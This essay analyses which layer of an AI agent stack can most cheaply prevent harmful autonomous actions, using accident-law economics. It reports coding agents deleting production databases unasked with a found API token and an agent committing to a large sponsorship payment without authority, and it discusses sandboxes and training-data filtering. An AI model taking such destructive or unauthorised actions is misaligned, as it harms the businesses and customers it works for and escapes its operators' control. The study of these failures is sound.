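# Which layer of the AI agent stack can most cheaply prevent harmful autonomous actions

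## The six layers of an agent and the economics of accidents

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, calling other companies' services and moving money. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Claude developer Anthropic, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or a person has to step in.

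Several firms are usually involved in one AI agent. One trained the model, another may run it, and others supply the services the agent calls. When the agent deletes the wrong records, more than one of these firms could have prevented the loss, but at very different costs. The economic analysis of accident law addresses this kind of problem, although it was developed for cases such as car crashes and straying cattle. Economists use it to determine which precautions are worth their cost and which liability rule would lead the party able to take them to do so.

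### One task, from the model to the effect

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into login details that did not match, and that the model tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

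Two layers had finished their work long before that moment. The *pretrainer*, the firm that trains the base model on large amounts of data, had given the model the general ability to write a working deletion request. The *post-trainer*, which shapes behaviour through further training, had influenced how readily the model stops to ask. Anthropic did both jobs for the model involved, Claude Opus 4.6, which was its flagship at the time. Anthropic says it puts its models in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause rather than assume. A trainer influences every later task, but it sees only its own tests and had no view of PocketOS.

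The *host* runs the model on its computers. At each turn of the loop, it receives the text so far (instructions, file contents, error messages) and returns the model's next output. The deletion command therefore passed through the host's machines as text before any program executed it. A host can scan for such commands, block them or cut off a customer, but it could not easily tell from the text whether the volume to be deleted held test data or a live business's data.

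A model only emits text. The harness turns that text into an executed command: Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the software scaffolding around a model, meaning the loop, the tools, the management of context and the guardrails. Cursor, which makes the coding product PocketOS was using, built this one. That makes Cursor a *deployer*, a firm that puts the agent to work. It writes the standing instructions and determines whether a command waits for human approval, and its software handles each command together with the context. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and a standing rule told the agent never to run destructive "git" commands unasked. (Git is a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is far worse than anything the rule names, but it is not a git command.)

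Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken, and the list became the most famous part of the story. It is poor evidence of why the agent broke them, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A *sandbox builder* makes the closed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The builder controls which files, networks and passwords are available inside that environment, and can log attempts to get out. At PocketOS, nobody had really done this job. The agent had access to a user's own machine, where it found an API token (a string of characters that works as a password between programs) in a file unrelated to its task.

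The agent used the token to send a single request to Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data. Railway was the *tool provider*, the firm whose service an agent calls to act. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the interface carried out the request just as it would have carried out one from an engineer's script. A tool provider sees the request and the account behind it, but not the task that led to it. It controls what each token permits and how final each action is. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent called gave them no time to do so. The live database disappeared in nine seconds, and the backups in the same volume disappeared from view with it.

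PocketOS was also a deployer, the business that set the task and the permissions. It knew what the data was worth but not what the token could do. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, writes that Railway did not warn of the token's wider powers or offer tokens of limited scope. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

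When customers arrived at rental counters the next morning to collect cars, the staff had no record of them. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays every deletion by 48 hours. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours. Newer models can make the same mistake. In July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

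### Who fills the layers, and what each one knows

Pretrainer, post-trainer, host, tool provider, sandbox builder and deployer are roles, and one firm often fills several. Anthropic trained the model inside Cursor's product, but it also sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. When a customer connects Claude Code directly to Anthropic's servers, Anthropic is the pretrainer, post-trainer, host and product maker.

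Definitions of "deployer" differ. The European Union's AI Act would call Cursor the "provider" of an AI system and PocketOS the "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, and call the business at the end a "user". For accidents, it is more useful to define the term broadly enough to include both the maker of the agent product and the business using it, because each sets some of the agent's permissions. The two firms still control different parts of the system, so PocketOS could not rebuild Cursor's harness and Cursor could not move PocketOS's backups.

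Knowledge is divided along the same lines. Reed and colleagues write that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know how they use the models but may never hear about the failures. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that a model's maker cannot fully anticipate some risks, because they arise only once somebody has combined the model with particular tools in a particular environment. The PocketOS token is a fair example. Its excessive permissions did no harm until a program searched the file where it was stored and used it.

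### The aim is the lowest total cost

A firm could rule out this sort of accident by never giving an agent a password to anything, but it would give up most of what agents are for. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi based *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) on this trade-off. He argued that, leaving justice aside, accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, of avoiding them, and of running the legal system. Preventing every accident would almost never minimise that total.

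Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, puts the core of this in one line. Let *x* be spending on precaution, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. The aim is to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

The product *p*(*x*)*h* is the expected harm. Shavell notes that the results also hold when precaution changes the size of the loss as well as its probability, which matters for agents. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, makes an agent's mistaken deletion request nearly harmless, though it doesn't stop the agent from sending one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, split expected harm into four factors: the probability of failure, the value exposed, the authority the agent holds, and the number of further steps the failure passes through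 before someone catches it. They offer the product of these factors as a conceptual aid, without measured values. Under this formula, a firm can reduce expected harm by narrowing an agent's authority, even if the model fails as often as before.

Courts used a version of this calculation before economists did. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had drifted from its pier and damaged other boats, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide how much care its owner owed. He reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden *B* was less than the probability of the accident *P* times the loss *L*, a rule now known as the Hand formula.

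Applied literally, the formula can require too much. Suppose a firm runs an agent on other people's records, and one accident would cost those people $200,000. The figures below are invented and are per agent per year.

| Precautions in place | Cost of precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Narrow token | $1,000 | 4% | $8,000 | $9,000 |
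| Narrow token, plus a confirmation step the agent cannot complete | $4,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Both of those, plus a person reading every command | $14,000 | 0.2% | $400 | $14,400 |

The reader costs $10,000 but removes only $1,600 of expected harm. Applying the formula to the whole package in the bottom row obscures this, because the total burden of $14,000 is less than the $20,000 of expected harm without precautions (*P* times *L*). The firm would therefore seem careless for not hiring the reader, even though the narrow token and the confirmation step provide nearly all of the reduction in expected harm.

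The test should instead compare margins, with *B* as the cost of the next precaution and the other side as the reduction in expected harm it brings. The narrow token is worth adding because it costs $1,000 and reduces expected harm by $12,000. The confirmation step is also worth adding, at $3,000 for a $6,000 reduction, but the reader costs more than the expected harm it prevents. If the firm can vary its spending smoothly, it should stop where the last dollar of precaution saves exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1. Even the best row leaves a one per cent chance of an accident each year, so an accident does not prove that the firm took too little care.

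### Why the victims cannot simply buy precaution

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) shows that a firm can have a reason to prevent harm even when the law does not make it pay, provided the parties can bargain. In its example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a neighbour's crops, and going from two steers to three destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, and he gives up that money by keeping the steer. Either way, he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. With costless bargaining, the herd is therefore the same size under both rules, though the rules differ in who ends up richer.

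The same argument applies to the table. If the firm owes its victims nothing, they would pay $1,000 for a narrow token that saves them $12,000, and $3,000 for a confirmation step that saves them $6,000. They would offer at most $1,600 for the reader, and the firm would refuse. The victims end up with the same precautions that a liable firm would have bought.

Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* goes on to reject costless bargaining as an unrealistic assumption, as the commentary *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* stresses. It then compares legal arrangements in a world where deals are expensive. Victims of agents often cannot make such deals at all. The people at the rental counters had probably never heard of PocketOS, let alone Railway, and nobody could have said in advance which of them an agent would harm. Even if they had all met beforehand, each would have gained by letting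 the others pay for the precaution. Reed and colleagues call such a person the recipient, someone who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

Without a bargain or liability, a $1,000 token saves the firm nothing, so the firm does not buy it. *Legal Theory*, a Harvard teaching page, similarly explains that a person who does not have to pay for a neighbour's injury will skip a safety device that would have been worth installing.

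Firms inside the agent stack are better placed, since contracts already connect many of them. But a contract only helps if the parties know what they are buying. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, careless restaurants lose business and the liability rule makes no difference. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for having a clean kitchen, so it has no reason to clean. PocketOS was like the diners who don't know each restaurant's risk. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do.

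### Strict liability and negligence

Lawmakers mostly choose between two rules. Under *strict liability* a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence* it pays only if it took less precaution than the law required. Either rule can lead a single injurer to take the right amount of care.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so its expected yearly cost is the last column of the table. It chooses the narrow token and the confirmation step because that row has the lowest total, $6,000.

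Suppose instead that the rule is negligence, and the court sets the standard at those same two precautions. A firm that meets the standard spends $4,000 and owes nothing if an accident happens. Dropping the confirmation step would save $3,000 but make the firm liable for $8,000 of expected harm, for a total cost of $9,000. Hiring the reader would add $10,000 without reducing the firm's liability. So the firm again takes only the two precautions.

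Shavell credits the general proof to a 1973 paper by Brown. The efficient level of precaution, *x*\*, minimises the total cost to society, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability the injurer bears that whole cost and so chooses *x*\*. Under negligence with the standard set at *x*\*, an injurer who meets the standard pays only *x*\*, and spending more is waste. Spending less makes the injurer liable and costs *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h* and therefore more than *x*\*. The injurer again chooses *x*\*.

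The proof assumes damages equal to the harm, an injurer with the money to pay them, and a court that gets the standard right. It also assumes that only one party can prevent the accident, which is not true of an agent stack. Even under these assumptions, strict liability and negligence differ in two ways. One is who bears the loss that remains after efficient care, which is $2,000 in the example. The firm bears it under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence.

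Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much a court has to know. Under strict liability, the court must measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine which precautions the firm took and which it should have taken, which means filling in the whole table. For example, someone would have to establish that a confirmation step cuts the chance of an accident from four per cent to one, and the two sides would be unlikely to agree on the figure.

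### How many agents to run

The number of accidents depends on both how much care people take and how much of the risky activity they do, which is called the activity level. A driver who keeps to the speed limit can still cause more accidents by driving twice as far. Shavell's 1980 article showed that strict liability and negligence have similar effects on care but different effects on the activity level.

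Each additional agent costs society $6,000 a year, of which $4,000 is precautions and $2,000 is remaining expected harm. A firm pays the full $6,000 under strict liability, but a careful firm pays only the $4,000 under negligence. Suppose a firm's first agent is worth $10,000 a year to it before precautions, the second $7,000, the third $5,000 and the fourth $3,000. The firm runs two agents under strict liability and three under negligence. It runs the third because the agent's $5,000 value exceeds the $4,000 the firm pays, even though the agent costs society $1,000 more than it is worth. If *b*(*z*) is the benefit of running *z* agents, a strictly liable firm expands until *b*′(*z*) = *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, and a firm facing negligence expands until *b*′(*z*) = *x*\*.

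For a firm that sells a service, the effect comes through the price. Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers who all take due care. Under negligence, fares do not include the cost of the injuries these drivers still cause to pedestrians, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Likewise, if careful sellers of coding agents are not liable for harm to strangers, the subscription price leaves out the cost of the harm that remains, and customers run more agents than they would if the price included it.

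A court could in principle treat running too many agents as negligent, but it would then have to decide how many agents a business ought to run. Shavell suggests that this difficulty may be why courts consider only the level of care. The negligence rule also fails to cover any other conduct that a court cannot observe or set a standard for. The survey gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. For agents, such conduct probably includes how closely anyone watches a long run. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to get these things right even if no court examines them.

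Strict liability has a matching weakness, because full compensation removes the victim's reason to be careful. A rental business sure of payment might not keep a second copy of tomorrow's bookings. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies damages to a victim who took too little care. This gives victims a reason to take care, but not to limit how often they do things that expose them to harm. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right levels of care and activity. He concluded that strict liability is the better choice where restraining injurers matters more than restraining victims. Restraining injurers clearly matters more when the victim is a stranger at a rental counter, who could hardly have done anything differently.

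In practice, negligence is the dominant rule, and Shavell describes strict liability as confined mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. American courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a condition that Shavell rejects in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Under that condition, the case for applying strict liability to agents would weaken as more firms ran them, which is when the activity level matters most. American law calls product liability strict, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the doctrine has drifted back toward negligence for design and warning defects, where the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the maker failed to warn adequately. Makers are still liable for manufacturing defects without proof of fault, and *Law Proofing the Future*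 treats the same rule as a viable option for AI systems.

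## Finding the cheapest prevention when several layers can act

Shavell's formula, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, contains a single *x* because a single party takes precautions. In an agent stack, six layers can each spend something. Let *x*₁ to *x*₆ be what the pretrainer, post-trainer, host, tool provider, sandbox builder and deployer spend each year on preventing one kind of accident, and let *L*(*x*₁, …, *x*₆) be the expected harm that remains. The aim is now to minimise

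*L*(*x*₁, …, *x*₆) + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₆.

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) starts from the two-party version, with one *x* for the injurer and one for the victim. With two parties or six, the right amount for each to spend depends on what the others do, and for some it may be nothing. Courts and economists often simplify the problem to finding the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. There is a clear cheapest cost avoider only when one party's precaution can replace everyone else's.

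### Alternative care and joint care

In early 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), citing a *New York Times* report of the case, lists the controls that might have stopped the agent: a spending cap, narrower authority, or a confirmation step before large commitments.

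Different firms could have supplied these controls, and any one control would probably have been enough. Once a payment service limits the agent to $500, a confirmation step for large sums prevents almost no additional harm. Economists use the term *alternative care* for cases where one party's precaution makes another's less useful.

The opposite case is *joint care*, in which one party's precaution makes another's more useful. Suppose a cloud company builds tokens that each permit only one kind of action. These prevent nothing if customers keep creating tokens that permit every action. Choosing the narrowest token doesn't help customers either if the company offers only one kind. Yao describes a similar pairing for agents that run for a long time. A single permission prompt at the start does little once the agent has been acting for days, so confirmation steps also need logs that show when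 the agent left its task.

Alternative and joint care differ in the sign of the cross effect, *L*ᵢⱼ = ∂²*L*/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ, which measures how layer *j*'s spending changes the effect of layer *i*'s next dollar on expected harm. That dollar reduces expected harm, so ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ is negative. If *L*ᵢⱼ is positive, spending by *j* moves ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ towards zero, so *i*'s next dollar prevents less harm, and the two layers are in alternative care. If *L*ᵢⱼ is negative, spending by *j* makes *i*'s next dollar prevent more harm, and they are in joint care. If it is zero, neither layer's spending changes how much harm the other's next dollar prevents.

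Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reserve the term "least-cost avoidance" for the extreme form of alternative care, where the second party should do nothing once the first has acted. In their example, someone is drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank. If one rescuer is sure to succeed, a second rescuer's effort is wasted. They also mention a looser usage, in which the least-cost avoider is whoever can provide additional care at the lowest cost relative to its benefit.

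The looser usage suits agents better because most safeguards against them let some harmful actions through, so a second safeguard may be worth having. But someone who applies it by adding one precaution at a time, keeping only those that prevent more harm than they cost, will miss cases of joint care, where two precautions work only together. For example, narrow tokens look worthless if nobody selects them, and so does careful selection if there are no narrow tokens to choose.

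### An example with 10,000 deployments

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 businesses each run an agent that can delete stored data, and each has a one per cent chance a year of losing $200,000 that way. Expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $20 million a year. Four layers can do something about it:

- The post-trainer can spend $3 million on training that stops 50 per cent of the losses.
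- The tool provider can delay every deletion for $0.5 million, which stops 80 per cent.
- A sandbox builder can close off the agent's environment for $1 million, which stops 70 per cent.
- The deployers can limit the agent's credentials to what its task needs and keep separate backups. This costs each of them $400, or $4 million altogether, and stops 90 per cent.

We assume for now that the safeguards fail independently, so that the sandbox stops 70 per cent of accidents whether or not the delay would have caught them. The harm that gets past both is then $20 million × 0.2 × 0.3, or $1.2 million.

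| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Post-trainer | $3m | $10m | $13m |
| Sandbox builder | $1m | $6m | $7m |
| Deployers | $4m | $2m | $6m |
| Tool provider | $0.5m | $4m | $4.5m |
| Tool provider and deployers | $4.5m | $0.4m | $4.9m |
| Tool provider and sandbox builder | $1.5m | $1.2m | $2.7m |
| Tool provider, sandbox builder and post-trainer | $4.5m | $0.6m | $5.1m |
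| All four | $8.5m | $0.06m | $8.56m |

If only one layer acts, it should be the tool provider, at a total cost of $4.5 million. The deployers would stop more accidents, but would spend $3.5 million more to prevent another $2 million of harm. If any combination of layers can act, the tool provider and the sandbox builder together have the lowest total cost of the sixteen combinations, at $2.7 million. A rule that could make only one layer act would waste at least $1.8 million a year here.

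The sandbox and the delay are a case of alternative care. The sandbox prevents $14 million of harm alone but only $2.8 million with the delay in place, which is still more than its $1 million cost. When safeguards fail independently, each one reduces the harm left for the others to prevent, so the cross effect is positive, but buying several can still be worthwhile. After these two, further safeguards would cost more than the harm they prevent. The deployers would spend $4 million to prevent another $1.08 million of harm, and the post-trainer would spend $3 million to prevent $0.6 million.

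### When safeguards fail together

It is convenient, but often doubtful, to assume that the two safeguards fail independently. An agent that finds an administrator's password might use it both to leave the sandbox and to cancel the delay. Let *r* be the share of accidents that would get past both safeguards. The total cost of using both is $1.5 million + *r* × $20 million. If the safeguards fail independently, *r* is six per cent, which gives the $2.7 million in the table.

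The delay alone costs society $4.5 million, so adding the sandbox saves money only if *r* is below 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the sandbox catches a quarter of the accidents that the delay misses, and the correlation between the two failures is about 0.49. In the worst case, every accident that gets past the delay also gets past the sandbox, so *r* is 20 per cent and the pair costs $5.5 million, $1 million more than the delay alone. In the best case, no accident gets past both, and the pair costs $1.5 million.

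Correlation does not change the ranking of single layers, since each still stops the same share of accidents on its own, but it does change which safeguard is the best one to add second. For the same $1 million, a weaker sandbox that caught half of the accidents the delay misses would bring the total to $3.5 million. It would be a better second safeguard than a sandbox that stops 70 per cent of all accidents but only a quarter of those the delay misses.

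Whoever runs one layer may also not know whether another layer's precautions are in place. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, compares this with defensive driving. He argues that when it is unclear who should take care and prevention is cheap, it is efficient for people to take more care than the usual standard requires. Suppose a deployer already runs its agent in the sandbox. Its own $400 precautions prevent $108 of expected harm a year if the tool provider delays deletions, and $540 if it does not, so they are worth taking only if the deployer thinks there is at least a 68 per cent chance that the delay is missing. At $100 they would be worth taking either way. Such doubt is realistic, since Railway's delay covered its dashboard but not the interface that the PocketOS agent used.

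### What moves the answer

The number of deployments matters because some costs are fixed and others recur with each deployment. Suppose there are *n* deployments, each facing $2,000 of expected harm a year. With the delay, the total is $500,000 + $400*n*, since the tool provider pays once and a fifth of the harm remains. With the deployers' precautions, the total is $600*n*, since each deployment spends $400 on precautions and still faces $200 of harm. The totals are equal at 2,500 deployments, so the deployers are the cheaper single layer below that number and the tool provider is cheaper above it.

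As the market grows, more fixed-cost precautions become worthwhile. With the delay already in place, adding the sandbox pays for itself from about 3,600 deployments, and adding the post-training to both pays for itself from 50,000. A finding about who can prevent an accident most cheaply can therefore go out of date within a few years, even if no safeguard changes.

Preventing more kinds of accident has a similar effect. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, point out that the cost of a safety device should be spread across all the accidents it prevents. If a $100 device would prevent ten accidents of equal size, avoiding each one costs $10. This matters most for training, which can affect what an agent does with every tool it uses. The example assigned the whole $3 million to a single kind of accident.

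Breadth matters more when the harm is irreversible. A delay works on deletions because somebody can still cancel them, but nobody can recall customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger. Suppose each deployment also has a separate one per cent chance a year of a $200,000 leak, which the delay and the backups don't help with. Limited credentials stop half the leaks at the same $400, and the sandbox and the training work as well as before. For leaks alone, the sandbox is then the best single layer, at a total of $7 million, and adding training exactly breaks even.

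With the delay and the sandbox already in place, training prevents $3 million of harm from leaks and $0.6 million from deletions, which together exceed its $3 million cost. The best set therefore becomes the tool provider, the sandbox builder and the post-trainer. The post-trainer looked like the most expensive preventer when deletions were the only concern, but it is worth including once some of the accidents cannot be undone.

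Local knowledge, by contrast, favors prevention by the deployer. The $200,000 loss is an average across businesses as different as one that tests toy programs and one that stores medical records. With the delay and the sandbox in place, limited credentials and backups aren't worth $400 to the average deployer, but they are to one that would lose more than about $740,000. Only the deployer is likely to know which group it is in. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the broader point that measures far upstream are less precise because they are chosen without such knowledge. Downstream firms can target measures more precisely, but this requires somebody to watch individual uses, and these firms may lack the means or the motive to do so.

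Safeguards also block useful actions, and the value of that lost work belongs in the *x*'s along with the money spent. The sandbox lowers the total by $1.8 million, or $180 per deployment. If closing off the network costs the average business more than $180 a year in work the agent can no longer do, the sandbox is not worth using. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to stop and ask, which delays people with nothing at risk as well as those with a live database. A 48-hour delay on deletions is attractive partly because it blocks little, although it would inconvenience a firm that needs to erase something immediately.

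### The dispute over who the cheapest cost avoider is

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch (2025) names the developer as the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. He argues that developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. He adds that AI systems are so opaque that others would struggle to find or repair a defect. He makes an exception for informed users. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should be liable for the result, and making developers pay in such cases could keep useful but imperfect tools off the market.

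"Developer", however, covers several layers. Herbosch means the developer of an agent or system, which at PocketOS could be Anthropic, Cursor or both. His point about opacity is also weaker for agents than for diagnostic tools. A tool provider can hold a deletion for two days without finding the defect in the model, or even knowing which model is calling. In the example, if only one precaution were taken, a $3 million training effort would have to prevent more than 92.5 per cent of deletion losses to beat the delay. The case for the developer is stronger where harm is irreversible and the same fault appears across many tools.

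Jack Solowey's Cato Institute commentary, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024), argues that users can prevent such violations more cheaply than providers can. It opposed a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. A broker-dealer or investment adviser that uses a general model has a compliance team and knows what it is doing with the model. Solowey extends the argument to individuals, because legal advice on one known activity usually costs less than a programme to guard against every possible violation.

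The argument about compliance teams is persuasive, because whether a trade is lawful depends on facts that a model's maker cannot see. The argument about individuals rests on the wrong comparison. One person's legal advice is surely cheaper than a provider's whole programme, but the programme would serve every customer, so its cost should be compared with the cost of the advice that all of them would have to buy. In the example, each deployer spends $400 and the tool provider spends $500,000, but 10,000 deployers together spend $4 million, eight times as much as the provider. Solowey could reply that no central programme would work well against violations that depend on local facts. That may be right, but it is a claim about effectiveness, and the commentary gives no figures for it.

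Herbosch and Solowey disagree partly because they are considering different cases. Herbosch has in mind a product that fails, and Solowey a customer who uses a product to break the law. *Mapping AI Policy* makes roughly the same distinction, suggesting that developers and deployers be liable for unpredictable failures and end users for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, it suggests that liability might extend to the whole production chain. It also notes that the cheapest avoider is often contestable. When a user acts on false medical advice from an AI system, the developer, the deployer, the platform that spread the advice and the user could each have prevented the harm at some cost.

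Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes basing liability on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it, without choosing a layer in advance. The relevant factors are who has the results of safety tests, who can change the agent's design or operation, and who has the technical skill and the money. Kolt prefers this test to asking who was to blame, because everyone involved could then point to the agent's autonomy. The law of human agents tends to hold a principal responsible for the agents it controls, so if courts copied it carelessly, a firm could escape liability by controlling its AI agent less.

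But Kolt's two criteria can point to different firms. In the example, the tool provider is best able to prevent a deletion, while the richest firm in the stack may well be the post-trainer. If a court assigned liability by wealth and made only the post-trainer pay, the post-trainer would have good reason to spend $3 million on training, for a total cost of $13 million when $4.5 million was possible. It could do better by paying the tool provider to add the delay, but only if the two firms can make that deal. Compensating victims is a good reason to consider a firm's resources, but it is a separate aim from finding the cheapest prevention, and Kolt gives no rule for trading one off against the other.

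All these answers require a court or legislator to work out who can prevent which harms, and at what cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare courts much of that work. Under their test, a judge decides only which party was in the best position to weigh precaution against expected harm and act on that comparison, instead of applying the Hand formula. That party bears the loss, so it has a reason to get the comparison right, whatever the judge would have thought of the result.

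They illustrate the test with a product that very occasionally causes a user to lose a leg. A printed warning doesn't make the user the better decision maker, because users can't tell whether they are susceptible. The manufacturer can compare the injuries with the cost of research into a safer product. If it sells an accurate test for susceptibility along with the product, the user may become the better decision maker. That is probably true for a cosmetic, since the user can pick another brand, but probably not for a drug that is the only way to save the user's life, because knowing about a risk is of little help to someone who can't avoid it.

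The test explains the PocketOS case fairly well. Railway, unlike PocketOS, knew what the token could do, and it could also compare the cost of a delay with the losses of all its customers. A general warning that agents sometimes delete things would have been like the warning about the leg. A clear label on the token, with a narrower token offered beside it, would have been closer to the susceptibility test and would have strengthened the case for leaving the loss with PocketOS.

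Calabresi and Hirschoff concede that the party best placed to decide is not always best placed to act, and that a court must then weigh the two advantages. Agent stacks add another difficulty, because the best set of precautions may involve several firms while the test picks only one. Calabresi's earlier definition suggests a solution. It defines the cheapest cost avoider as the party that an arbitrary bearer of the loss would find it most worthwhile to bribe to take precautions. Whoever held the $20 million loss in the example would go first to the tool provider and then to the sandbox builder. A well-chosen decision maker could therefore secure the best set of precautions through contracts, if it knew what the other layers could do and could negotiate with them cheaply.

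Segal (2026) builds on this test in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, arguing that the old concept grew up around simple accidents, where the person best able to prevent harm could usually also judge whether prevention was worthwhile. With AI, the doctor, driver or loan officer nearest the injury looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the system that caused it. Segal would put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and govern the risks of a whole system. Signs of this role include control over training data, model architecture and monitoring, and the ability to see how risks appear across a population of users.

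This is a useful warning against blaming whoever was closest, which at PocketOS would have been the company that stored the token. It does less to show that the older concept is obsolete, because a person who cannot prevent a harm was never its cheapest avoider, however visible that person was. Segal's case studies are medical AI, autonomous vehicles and credit scoring. In an agent stack, his signs point to different parties. The trainer controls the data and the architecture, the host can monitor the requests, and a tool provider can observe how agents built on many models use its service. At PocketOS the first two signs point to Anthropic, but Railway controlled the 48-hour delay.

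## What pretrainers and post-trainers can prevent

In the example with 10,000 deployments, the cost of training and the number of harmful deletions it stops were assumptions. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have measured how training affects dangerous knowledge and reckless conduct. The effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly complete, depending on the harm. Costs are harder to establish because the published figures are in training days and computing time rather than dollars.

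A pretrainer mostly influences what a model knows. A post-trainer mostly influences what the model does with that knowledge.

### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A pretrainer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across hundreds of billions of words. The model acquires whatever abilities help it predict, so the pretrainer controls those abilities mainly by choosing the text. The pretrainer can leave material out or add it, and developers commonly add specialised documents near the end of training.

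In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed from a model's training data biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search cleared about 92 per cent of the documents because they contained fewer than two suspect terms. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected the dangerous ones. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

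The team trained some models on filtered text and others on unfiltered text, all with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When questions about the removed biology did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. It then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller, specialised set of text). They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million words or pieces of words. In earlier studies, safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

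Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing cost would not deter a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text is harder to get. The relatively harmless dataset they used as a stand-in cost its makers more than $200,000, including its test questions.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word pieces from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models,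 which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than any in these studies. Scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, fell slightly, while scores in other subjects held up.

*DETER* (2026), a paper on making models harder to fine-tune, cites a further finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering works less well if it starts later in training. A pretrainer therefore can't cheaply add filtering to a model it has already built.

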